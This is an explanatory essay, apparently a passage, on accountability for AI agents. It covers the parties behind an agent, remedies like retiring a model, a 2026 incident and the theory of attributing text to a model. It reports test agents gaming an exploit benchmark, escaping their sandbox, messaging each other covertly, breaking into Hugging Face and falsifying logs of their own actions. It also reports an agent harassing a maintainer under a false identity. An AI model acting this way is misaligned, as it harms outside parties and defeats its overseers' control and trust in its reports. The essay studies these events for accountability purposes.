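# Accountability for AI agents: can identifying the responsible model justify restricting or retiring it?

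## What does accountability for an AI agent mean?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as booking a trip, answering customers' emails or repairing software. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its developer makes it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output fits a very large body of examples. A model on its own can only produce text, but an agent can use a model to send emails, pay for tickets or change files.

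When an AI agent's action harms somebody, people ask what happened, who has to answer for it, and how to prevent a repeat, as they would after any accident. Someone also has to decide whether the model behind the agent should stay in use, when that same model is often running many other agents, most of them harmless.

### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools, and a program loop that ties them together. Tools let the agent do things outside the model, like searching the web, running code or sending messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, calls the tools and the connecting code "scaffolding".

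In each cycle of the loop, the program sends the model one block of text containing the instructions, the user's request and a record of everything so far. The model returns text. If that text contains a request to use a tool, such as sending a certain message to a certain address, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit that someone set, so an agent without a limit may keep running.

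Small changes outside the model can therefore make a very different agent. For example, a model that can send unlimited messages can do much more harassing than the same model limited to one message a day. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots, so safety depends on the prompts, tools and surroundings as well as on the model.

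*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Learning that a harmful agent ran on some version of GPT therefore rules out very little. Nine of the 30 also let customers choose between models from different suppliers, so an agent that ran on GPT last month may run on Claude today under the same name.

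### Who stands behind an agent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties. The developer trains the model. The deployer runs an agent built on that model and sets the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. The user starts a session and gives the agent a goal. Two more parties matter once something goes wrong: the host, whose servers run the model, and the person harmed, who may never have dealt with any of the others.

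Host and developer are often the same company, but some firms make a business of hosting open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A deployer with enough hardware can also host such a model itself, and then no outside company has a log of what it did. Each party controls something different and holds different evidence:

| Party | What it controls | What it can show an investigator |
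|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and release | Test results and documentation of the model |
| Host | The servers and the access to them | A log of each call to the model: input, output, time, account |
| Deployer | Instructions, tools, permissions, loop | The agent's settings and a record of its actions |
| User | The particular request | The user's side of the session |
| Person harmed | Nothing in the system | The messages, charges or damage |

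*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an observability gap. Those who deal with the agent see what it does, but not the model calls or the account that paid for them. The host sees the calls and the account, but not what the agent did in the world. (The paper calls the host the "vendor" and the deployer the "operator".) *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, similarly concludes that no single party in the chain has a complete view of how the system behaves.

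In real products, the roles are even harder to separate. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a tool called Breeze that lets its customers build agents by filling in a template. The platform automatically picks the model, which is always one of OpenAI's. The customer has no way to inspect that model, and HubSpot cannot foresee everything the agent will be used for. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer.

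With so many parties involved, each can blame another. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds too late that it has bought a non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required the user's approval before any purchase, the user could have kept their credit card away from software with known faults, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one human or company should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, but they leave open which one.

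### Accountability, liability and blame

Everyday speech treats "accountable", "liable" and "to blame" as near synonyms. For agents the differences matter a good deal.

Much of the writing on AI accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, he treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify what it did. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body, can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose consequences every time, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone also falls short, because a company could publish every log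 it has and still face no one with the standing to question it.

An agent's developer, host and deployer can all be actors in this sense, but a model cannot, at least today. It can generate text in the form of an explanation, which an investigator may find useful, but nothing that happens to the model works as a consequence. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, point out that nobody can sue or punish an AI system, and that it cannot feel remorse. They hold that no improvement in engineering or regulation will remove the problem.

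Courts routinely deal with companies, which cannot feel remorse, so an AI agent's lack of remorse does not by itself show that it can't be held accountable. Unlike an agent, however, a company has money, a business to protect and managers who want to keep their jobs. Some scholars have proposed legal personhood for agents together with compulsory insurance. That would create a fund for victims, but some person or company would still have to pay the premiums.

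Liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise put it right, and it can exist where nobody did anything blameworthy. In the United States, courts usually judge defective products under strict liability, so a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). A company can also settle a claim without explaining anything, which is liability with hardly any accountability. Conversely, a company can be held accountable without being liable, as when a regulator questions it for months and concludes that it owes nothing.

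Moral blame depends on what somebody knew, intended and could have done. An engineer who saw abusive messages during testing and kept quiet may deserve blame even if the law makes the employer pay all the damages.

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", which long predates AI, in which outsiders can rarely work out who inside a large organisation contributed what to a bad result. Courts and regulators often get round this by holding the whole organisation to account without first establishing what each official did. A forum dealing with a harmful agent can likewise hold the deployer to account and leave the inner workings for later. But this approach works best within one organisation, and the people who contribute to an agent's behaviour often work for three or four separate companies, none of which has to answer for the others.

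### Four findings

An investigation into a harmful agent may need up to four findings:

- which model produced the output or action (model attribution);
- which customer account or deployer ran the agent (account attribution);
- which component or step of the system caused the harm (failure attribution);
- who owed a legal duty to the person harmed, and what that duty was.

An invented case, adapted from one that Chocron and colleagues use, shows how much these can differ. A chain of gyms has an agent handle its customer service and instructs it to keep members from cancelling. Messages that play on guilt work. Within a few weeks, the agent is sending thirty messages a day to a member who asked to leave, and in some of them it tells her that her trainer will lose his job.

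If the messages come from the gym's own address, the deployer is obvious, but the model may still be unknown. For example, the gym might have bought the agent from a software firm that switches between model suppliers based on price and keeps no record of which model wrote which message.

Now suppose the messages come from throwaway addresses and give no company name, but a software error has left the model's exact name in one of them. The member can identify the model, but any of its customers could be responsible for the messages.

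A former employee of the software firm might instead leak a settings file. The file sets no limit on the number of messages and has no rule for stopping when somebody says no, and every model that testers run with it pesters people. This is good evidence of what failed, but the firm sold the same file to two hundred businesses, each of which chose its own model, so the file can't show which model or account was involved.

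The duty can also be established first. Suppose the membership contract obliges the gym to stop all contact within a week of a cancellation. The gym has then broken its duty to the member, regardless of whether the agent ran on the gym's account or a marketing contractor's, which model wrote the messages, or what went wrong internally. She can bring her complaint without those three findings.

Something close to the version with the throwaway addresses has already happened. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident involving OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. An OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source software project after its proposed change to the project was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its deployer, so the agent was the only visible "actor" and the maintainer had no one to hold to account.

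Attributing a failure is also difficult, as the gym example shows on a small scale. Chocron and colleagues trace unintended harm to three sources: the agent misreads its goal or pursues it too hard, the deployer sets the task up badly, or outside content (such as a web page with hidden instructions) redirects the agent. The gym's instruction to prevent cancellations was careless, and the model took it to an extreme that no decent employee would have. Whether the instruction or the model's output counts as the failure depends partly on what a deployer may reasonably expect of a model.

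### What a remedy acts on

Damages and fines apply to people and companies, but four other measures apply to a model. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between these four.

Restriction limits who may use a model, for what, or with which tools. For example, a host might bar the use of a model in agents that send unsolicited messages. Withdrawal stops further supply, so new customers can't sign up and no one can download another copy from the developer. In a recall, the host also cuts off existing customers, or the developer tries to recover or disable copies already in circulation. Decommissioning, or retirement, ends all use of the model. The developer may then delete the weights or keep them in secure storage.

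Other measures act on a single deployment. A host that has found the right account can warn the deployer, slow the agent down, suspend it or shut it off. In the gym's case, suspending the agent or shutting it off would stop the messages the same day without affecting anyone else. Decommissioning the model would also stop them, but it would stop every other agent running on that model too, and the gym could switch to a different model the next morning with the same settings file.

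Decommissioning does not punish a model in any useful sense. The harm falls on the developer, who loses sales, and on customers, who lose a service even if they did nothing wrong. Decommissioning has to be justified mainly as prevention, on the grounds that the model is too dangerous to leave in use and no milder measure would be enough.

### Where the question comes from

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) called for rules on culpability for systems built on language models, especially agents. They wrote that it was unclear who should be responsible when such a system harms someone. In 2023, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed making companies liable for harm from their models. One objection was that developers would struggle to prevent misuse of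 a model after releasing it openly.

In the survey's own view, developers are technically best placed to find and fix faults because they have the money and privileged access to do it, but disclosing a fault may hurt their business. Users, deployers and developers could each carry part of the responsibility, to different degrees.

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024, revised 2025) study whether investigators can trace cyberattacks and disinformation to the language models behind them. They call attribution essential for deciding whether to restrict or decommission a model, and add that accountability ultimately lies with humans. But identifying the model does not establish which humans are accountable. A decision to retire the model also requires some reason to think that the model caused the problem, rather than a missing limit in a settings file.

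## What happened when OpenAI traced a hack to its own models?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. OpenAI had been running the agents to test how good its models were at hacking, and they had got out of the test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible. It then identified the two models behind the agents, shut one down and kept selling the other.

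### From an unknown attacker to a named model

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But some tasks were impossible, and many agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages, then a way onto the internet, and targeted Hugging Face because it might hold material about the test.

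In August OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed chronology, from which most of these dates come:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity knocks out an internal server |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests reach the internet |
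| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence, and OpenAI makes the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part in public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model and its relatives |

By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had used a language model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. From these it could reconstruct the order of the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company was sure that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model powered the agents. It suspected either a hosted model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open-weight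 model that had none.

Neither guess was right. Most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI had never released, and the rest ran on a commercial model whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced. Even a perfect method of matching the attackers' behaviour against every model on the market would not have identified the prototype.

OpenAI first linked its models to the Hugging Face hack while investigating a different attack. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research systems, which agents in further test runs were breaking into. Nothing yet suggested a connection to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, began stopping the tests, and found that agents had been keeping files in someone's account on an outside storage service. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face.

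OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its own investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says the link was recognised when Hugging Face replied about the credentials. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

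So Hugging Face had a server name that could point to the company responsible, but not to the model. Identifying the particular model required OpenAI's internal records of the test runs. OpenAI had all of those records because it was the developer, host and deployer. In a commercial case, they would often be split between companies.

OpenAI had the records but did not act on them in time. On 27 June an alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing the internal network, but the people on call advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. It fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response, and estimates that the company's current monitoring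 would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

On 21 July, soon after making the link, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to a combination of its own models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a stronger model that the company had not released. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the combination in the article, although its headline blamed only one model.

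### Two models with unequal parts

The unreleased model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it, for research. Agents running on this model carried out the main break-in, taking control of servers and copying private data and code.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and its agents did less than the prototype agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, one Sol agent tried exposed credentials and created a new page on Hugging Face's platform. Another repeated a method other agents had already used and ran its own code on a different Hugging Face server. Two more read private data, and one of them copied some of it into a public dataset. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026)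 estimated that about 95% of the agents were prototype agents and 5% were Sol agents, but they could not exclude a small contribution from other models.

These figures describe who took part but don't measure how dangerous each model is. Two equally risky models would have produced the same split if OpenAI had launched about twenty times as many prototype agents as Sol agents. Sol's agents also benefited from credentials and methods that others had posted, so the episode doesn't show how far they would have got alone. Still, an agent that runs its own code on another company's production server has done something serious, whatever its share of the total.

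Some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a third model, which was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. This internal model was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, but the two differed in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) carried OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face exploits, which fits the technical report. Still, anyone who wants to restrict "the model" behind an incident has to decide whether that means one set of weights or the whole family.

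### What OpenAI did to the prototype and to Sol

OpenAI restricted the prototype and the models related to it. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the prototype and its close relatives and had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another saved version that was still in light use. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and cut off its own researchers' access.

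OpenAI decommissioned the model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi reproduces a reporter's notes of a conversation in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the "rogue model" as permanently deactivated. But OpenAI reported storing the weights securely rather than deleting them, so it could presumably still reverse the decision.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the prototype because it had been locked away. They had the records of what its agents did in July, but they could not test whether the same model would attack again if it had solvable tasks or normal safeguards. An investigator needs to run a model to find out why it behaved badly, but a company worried about a repeat has good reason to stop everyone from running it. Keeping the weights at least allows a supervised experiment later.

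Locking the prototype also cannot undo any influence it already had on other models. A research model can, for instance, generate training data for a commercial one. The investigators' scope did not include whether this prototype would have contributed to products in this or a similar way.

GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the market. Wijk and colleagues described it as publicly deployed at the end of August, and OpenAI's reports on the incident mention no withdrawal, recall or new limit on customers' use. The changes that affected Sol were internal to OpenAI, which now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at Sol's level or above when the company trains the model by reward or tests it with tools.

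The best case for treating Sol differently is that the Sol agents in the test ran without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure it should leave alone during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. If that holds up, the same weights can be very dangerous in one system and much less so in another, and withdrawing Sol from customers would have prevented little.

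But OpenAI called some of these experiments preliminary, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the attack's steps, but did not investigate this. The prototype had also been running without those safeguards, so their absence alone cannot explain why OpenAI retired it and kept the other model. The prototype's much larger part in the attack or its training for persistence might explain the decision. The prototype was also easier to retire because nobody outside OpenAI was using it.

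### Steps that did not depend on finding the culprit

The break-in at Hugging Face ended before anybody knew which model was behind it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. By the time it disclosed the break-in, it had closed the weaknesses they first used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but it still didn't know who the attacker was. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, a day before it connected them to the break-in.

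Several of OpenAI's later measures were not aimed at the prototype either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, which it expects to add roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and had not started by 26 August.

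OpenAI gave a separate reason for delaying Astra. Early evidence suggested the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. This reason would have applied even if the Hugging Face attack had never happened, because it concerned what Astra might be able to do. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

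The training pause and the delay both held up future products, so they were commercially more serious than the loss of a research prototype. OpenAI didn't need to know which model had attacked Hugging Face to do either. The pause did require some attribution, because OpenAI had no reason to distrust its research systems until it learned that the agents were its own.

### The outside investigation

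OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data.

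OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that the agents had improvised. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

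The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Anyone who uses an agent's logs to determine responsibility therefore has to check whether the agent could alter them.

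The investigation also changed the account of what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had said they were trying to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, an outside team with access to the agents' reasoning, were able to correct this within weeks. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate. At Hugging Face, the agents mainly looked for information about how the test was scored, so that a faked solution would pass. They assumed the test included a check that OpenAI's version did not have.

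The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They reported that Sol made errors they did not catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have detected one. They also estimated that they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

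The terms of the work imposed other limits. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier episodes in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement listed seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and response were.

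OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls during editing, though they stood by their findings.

Critics replied that an investigation is hardly independent when the company being investigated chooses the period, agrees the questions and edits the result, and the investigators need its goodwill to be invited back. This objection is weaker against the main counts, which were unflattering to OpenAI, than against the choice of questions. Someone deciding whether to retire a model would want to know above all whether the July behaviour was part of a pattern and whether it could have been worse, and the agreement excluded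 both questions.

In Bovens' terms, the three investigators could, within limits, question OpenAI and reach a judgement, but they could not impose consequences, which would have to come from a body such as a court or a regulator. The Decoder reported in late July that METR had asked for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to carry out, or at least review, the investigation of the most serious ones.

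### If the company or the model had been different

OpenAI chose to disclose most of what is publicly known about the models in this case. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish this level of detail or to let outside researchers in. If OpenAI had kept quiet on 20 July, Hugging Face would still have had a server name and a storage account to follow up, and might well have traced the attack to OpenAI. But it would have had much more trouble finding out about a prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used. And if the attacker had been a criminal running an open-weight model on private machines, no developer would have had any record of the attack.

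Retiring the prototype was also unusually cheap. It had no customers, so OpenAI gave up some research but no sales. OpenAI kept Sol, which did have customers, but this does not prove that money decided the matter, because Sol played a much smaller part in the attack. The July 2026 attack did not really test whether a developer will retire a model that it depends on, because most of the damage was not done by a commercial model.

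## Can a model be identified from its output alone?

Hugging Face could not identify the model that had attacked it, and OpenAI did so only because it had records of its own test runs. Often there are no such records, or nobody will hand them over, and an investigator has only what the agent wrote, such as emails, posts or code. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that even an endless supply of such output may not be enough to identify the model. They divide a problem from the mathematical theory of learning into four cases and show that in three of them no method can reliably find the right model.

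In the version published in *PLOS Complex Systems* in February 2026, Cebrian and colleagues still call attribution in realistic settings "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". The proofs are correct after small repairs, but their assumption about how the output reaches the investigator fits most agents poorly.

### Identification in the limit

Cebrian and colleagues begin by treating each model as the set of all the texts it could produce. This set is a formal language, which in mathematics means a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. An investigator who works out which language the samples come from has identified the model, unless another model has the same language.

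E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 when examples are enough to identify a language, partly because he was interested in how children learn to speak. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes his set-up. A learner receives an endless sequence of strings from an unknown language. Every string in the language eventually appears, but the strings can come in any order and repeat any number of times. After each string, the learner names a language. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language and never changes its answer again. A collection of languages is "identifiable in the limit" if a single method succeeds for every language in the collection, whatever order the strings come in.

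A learner can correctly identify the source of its data without ever being able to confirm it. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection when you don't know which intersection is the last. An investigator with a deadline would want to know whether the answer reached by then is correct.

### Tell-tale sets

Gold's learner sees only strings that belong to the language, so no example can show that its guess includes strings that don't. If the true language contains only x, and the learner guesses the language containing x and xx, every example will be x, which fits the guess.

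In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can avoid this trap. Each language L in the collection must have a tell-tale set, a finite set T of strings from L such that no other language in the collection contains all of T and lies wholly inside L. There must also be a program that can list the tell-tale strings for any language in the collection. Once all of T has appeared, the learner can safely guess L. If the true language is a different one, it must contain a string outside L, and that string will eventually appear and show that the guess was wrong.

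Cebrian and colleagues state this condition in two ways that are not equivalent. One is Angluin's version. The other, which is too strict, says that no other language in the collection may contain T. For example, the languages {x} and {x, xx} fail the strict version because any tell-tale set for the smaller language is also contained in the larger one. Yet a learner can easily tell them apart by guessing the smaller language until xx appears. The paper's proofs use Angluin's version, so the slip does not affect the results.

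### The four cases

The four cases depend on whether the list of candidate models is finite or infinite and whether the models are deterministic or probabilistic. Here, a "deterministic" model is defined only by which strings it can produce, not by how likely it is to produce each one. The paper's examples use an alphabet with a single letter, x.

For an infinite list of deterministic models, imagine that Model 1 can write only x, Model 2 can write x and xx, Model 3 can write anything up to three letters, and so on without end. One further model, the unlimited one, can write x any number of times. An investigator who has seen x, xx and xxx can't tell Model 3 from the unlimited model. More samples do not help, because however long the longest string so far, some limited model can write it too. The unlimited model therefore has no tell-tale set, and the collection is not identifiable. (As printed,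 the example gives the unlimited model the empty string as well, which no other model can write and which would give it away at once. The example works if the empty string is left out.)

In practice, the limited models are supposed to be fine-tuned ones, which are existing models trained further on a smaller dataset. Cebrian and colleagues assume that fine-tuning can make a base model write all the texts in a chosen finite set and no others. But fine-tuning mostly shifts probabilities. A language model normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny chance, so fine-tuning rarely makes it unable to write a given text.

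Identifying a model from an infinite list is no easier when the models are probabilistic. In Gold's set-up, strings need not appear as often as the model would produce them, so one cannot infer the model's probabilities from the sequence.

A finite list of deterministic models is identifiable. If the only candidates are Models 1, 2 and 3, then xxx is a tell-tale for Model 3 and xx for Model 2. In general, an investigator can build a tell-tale set for a language L by picking one string from L that is missing from each smaller candidate language inside it. The set is finite because the list of languages is finite.

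The paper's new result covers the remaining case, a finite list of probabilistic models, and two models are enough to prove it. Both can write any string of one or more x's. Their probabilities are based on a baseline in which a string of n letters has probability 1/2ⁿ. Model A multiplies the baseline by 3/4 when n is odd and by 3/2 when n is even. Model B multiplies it by 5/4 when n is odd and by 1/2 when n is even. If the investigator is shown x, xx, xxx and so on in order of length, the sequence contains every string that either model can write, so Gold's rules allow it for both. Any method will give the same answers whichever model is the true one, so it must fail for at least one of them.

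This case is closest to real language models. Cebrian and colleagues point out that people can get a large model to write almost anything, so models differ mainly in what they tend to write.

### When the output is random

Cebrian and colleagues describe Gold's set-up as the most favourable one for the investigator, since the samples never run out. They reason that if attribution fails there, it will surely fail in practice. But the set-up is also very harsh, because whoever arranges the sequence can hide how often the model produces each string. An agent that simply sends what its model generates does not hide this. They concede that random samples might reveal the difference between the two models over time. They don't work out how long this would take, but for their own example it takes very little time.

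Under the baseline, the odd lengths have a total probability of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, and the even lengths have the remaining 1/3. Model A therefore produces an odd-length string with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and Model B with probability 5/4 × 2/3 = 5/6. Within each group, odd or even, the two models give the strings the same relative probabilities, so the investigator only needs to note whether each string's length is odd or even. An odd length is 5/3 times as likely under Model B as under Model A, and an even length is three times as likely under Model A as under Model B.

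Suppose Model A is the source and the investigator starts with no preference. Each string then changes the logarithm of the odds in favour of Model A by an average of

½ ln(3/5) + ½ ln 3 = ½ ln(9/5) ≈ 0.29.

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which the investigator can expect to reach after about 24 strings. With 12 odd and 12 even strings, for example, the odds are (9/5)¹² to 1, or about 1,157 to 1. If Model B is the source, the average is 0.24 nats, so the investigator needs about 29 strings.

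With so few samples, the evidence can still point to the wrong model by chance. In about 3% of cases, 24 strings from Model A would include so many odd ones that the evidence would favour Model B. With 100 strings, this would happen in about 1 in 10,000 cases.

Vitányi and Chater had already proved a much more general result, which is that if the samples are independent random draws, some program will, with probability 1, eventually settle on the right distribution. This works even for an infinite list of candidates, provided that a computer can enumerate the list and the true distribution is on it. As the samples accumulate, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities. The program keeps choosing the earliest candidate on the list that best fits those frequencies, and eventually its choice stops changing. Vitányi and Chater remark that negative results in this field often depend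 on unnatural sequences designed to mislead the learner.

Under these conditions, neither negative result for probabilistic models holds, except when two models have exactly the same distribution, since no test could tell them apart.

### How much text is enough?

Real text is much harder to work with than strings of x's. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of just ten tokens, so an investigator can't estimate their frequencies by counting. For this reason, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, consider attribution from samples alone intractable.

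Their tool, Anubis, uses the suspect model itself to calculate how probable each sample is. It groups the samples by that probability and compares the number in each group with the number expected from fresh output by the suspect model. With about 2,000 samples of computer code, it could usually distinguish batches that came mostly from the suspect model from batches that came mostly from another. However, Anubis tests the batch as a whole and does not show which model produced any particular sample.

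Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, test which candidate model wrote a single text. For each candidate, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, then average the results. The candidate with the lowest average is the best match. They prove that the risks of naming the wrong model and of missing the right one both fall exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the candidates differ by some minimum amount per token.

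The guarantee is very loose, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an average difference of 0.3 nats per token, the bound guarantees an error below one in 1,000 only with at least 2.6 million tokens. The test did far better in practice. On texts of 300 tokens, with four known candidates, it wrongly attributed a text to a given model at most 2% of the time, but it missed up to 14% of the texts by Llama 3, whose close relative Llama 2 was also a candidate. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and likewise concludes that ordinary text often reveals which model wrote it.

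Besides the text, these tests require each candidate model's probabilities, which are easy to obtain for an open-weight model. Some hosts also supply them for closed models, but Anthropic's interface for Claude does not. Radvand and colleagues show that an investigator can estimate the missing probabilities by sampling the model repeatedly at each position in the text, and that 1,000 samples per position are usually enough. A 300-token text would then require 300,000 samples from each candidate.

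The prompt is a bigger difficulty. A model's probabilities depend on its instructions and on everything in the record so far, and someone who receives a threatening email sees neither. The same model will write differently when told to sound like a lawyer than when told to sound like a teenager, so each candidate is a large family of distributions. An agent's messages are also not independent draws, since each can depend on the ones before. For such sequences, Vitányi and Chater have only a weaker result. Their program settles on a process that could well have produced the data, but other processes may fit equally well.

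### Deliberate disguise

A careful attacker can recreate some of the difficulty in Gold's set-up. Someone running Model A could discard four out of every five even-length strings and send the rest. Five-sixths of the remaining strings would be odd-length, exactly as with Model B, and no number of samples would reveal the filtering. This is much harder with real text, because the attacker has to know the other model's probabilities and generate a lot of surplus output. Because a person has to set up this filtering, random sampling is a fair approximation for an agent that goes wrong by accident, while Gold's assumption better fits a patient attacker.

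Cebrian and colleagues also worry that every model will be able to write in the style of every other, so that anyone can disown an incriminating text. They cite a 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, which shows that a program can go on producing new, valid strings from an unknown language forever without ever identifying the language. However, the theorem covers only which strings belong to a language, not how often each one appears. An imitation could keep producing new, valid strings and still fail a test based on frequencies.

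### How many candidates are there?

Even with random output, the investigator needs a list of candidate models. Cebrian and colleagues estimate how long that list might be from Stanford University's Ecosystem Graphs, a catalogue of AI models and datasets. Their January 2025 data include 359 language models and 112 datasets.

Let C be the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of datasets. If anyone can fine-tune an open model on any one of the datasets, the number of candidates is

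N = C + O × (1 + D).

The 1 stands for the original open model. Allowing two datasets at once adds all D(D − 1)/2 possible pairs inside the brackets, and allowing three adds every possible trio. The counts below assume, for illustration, that 89 of the 359 models are closed and 270 are open. Cebrian and colleagues calculated the doubling times from the growth between 2019 and 2025.

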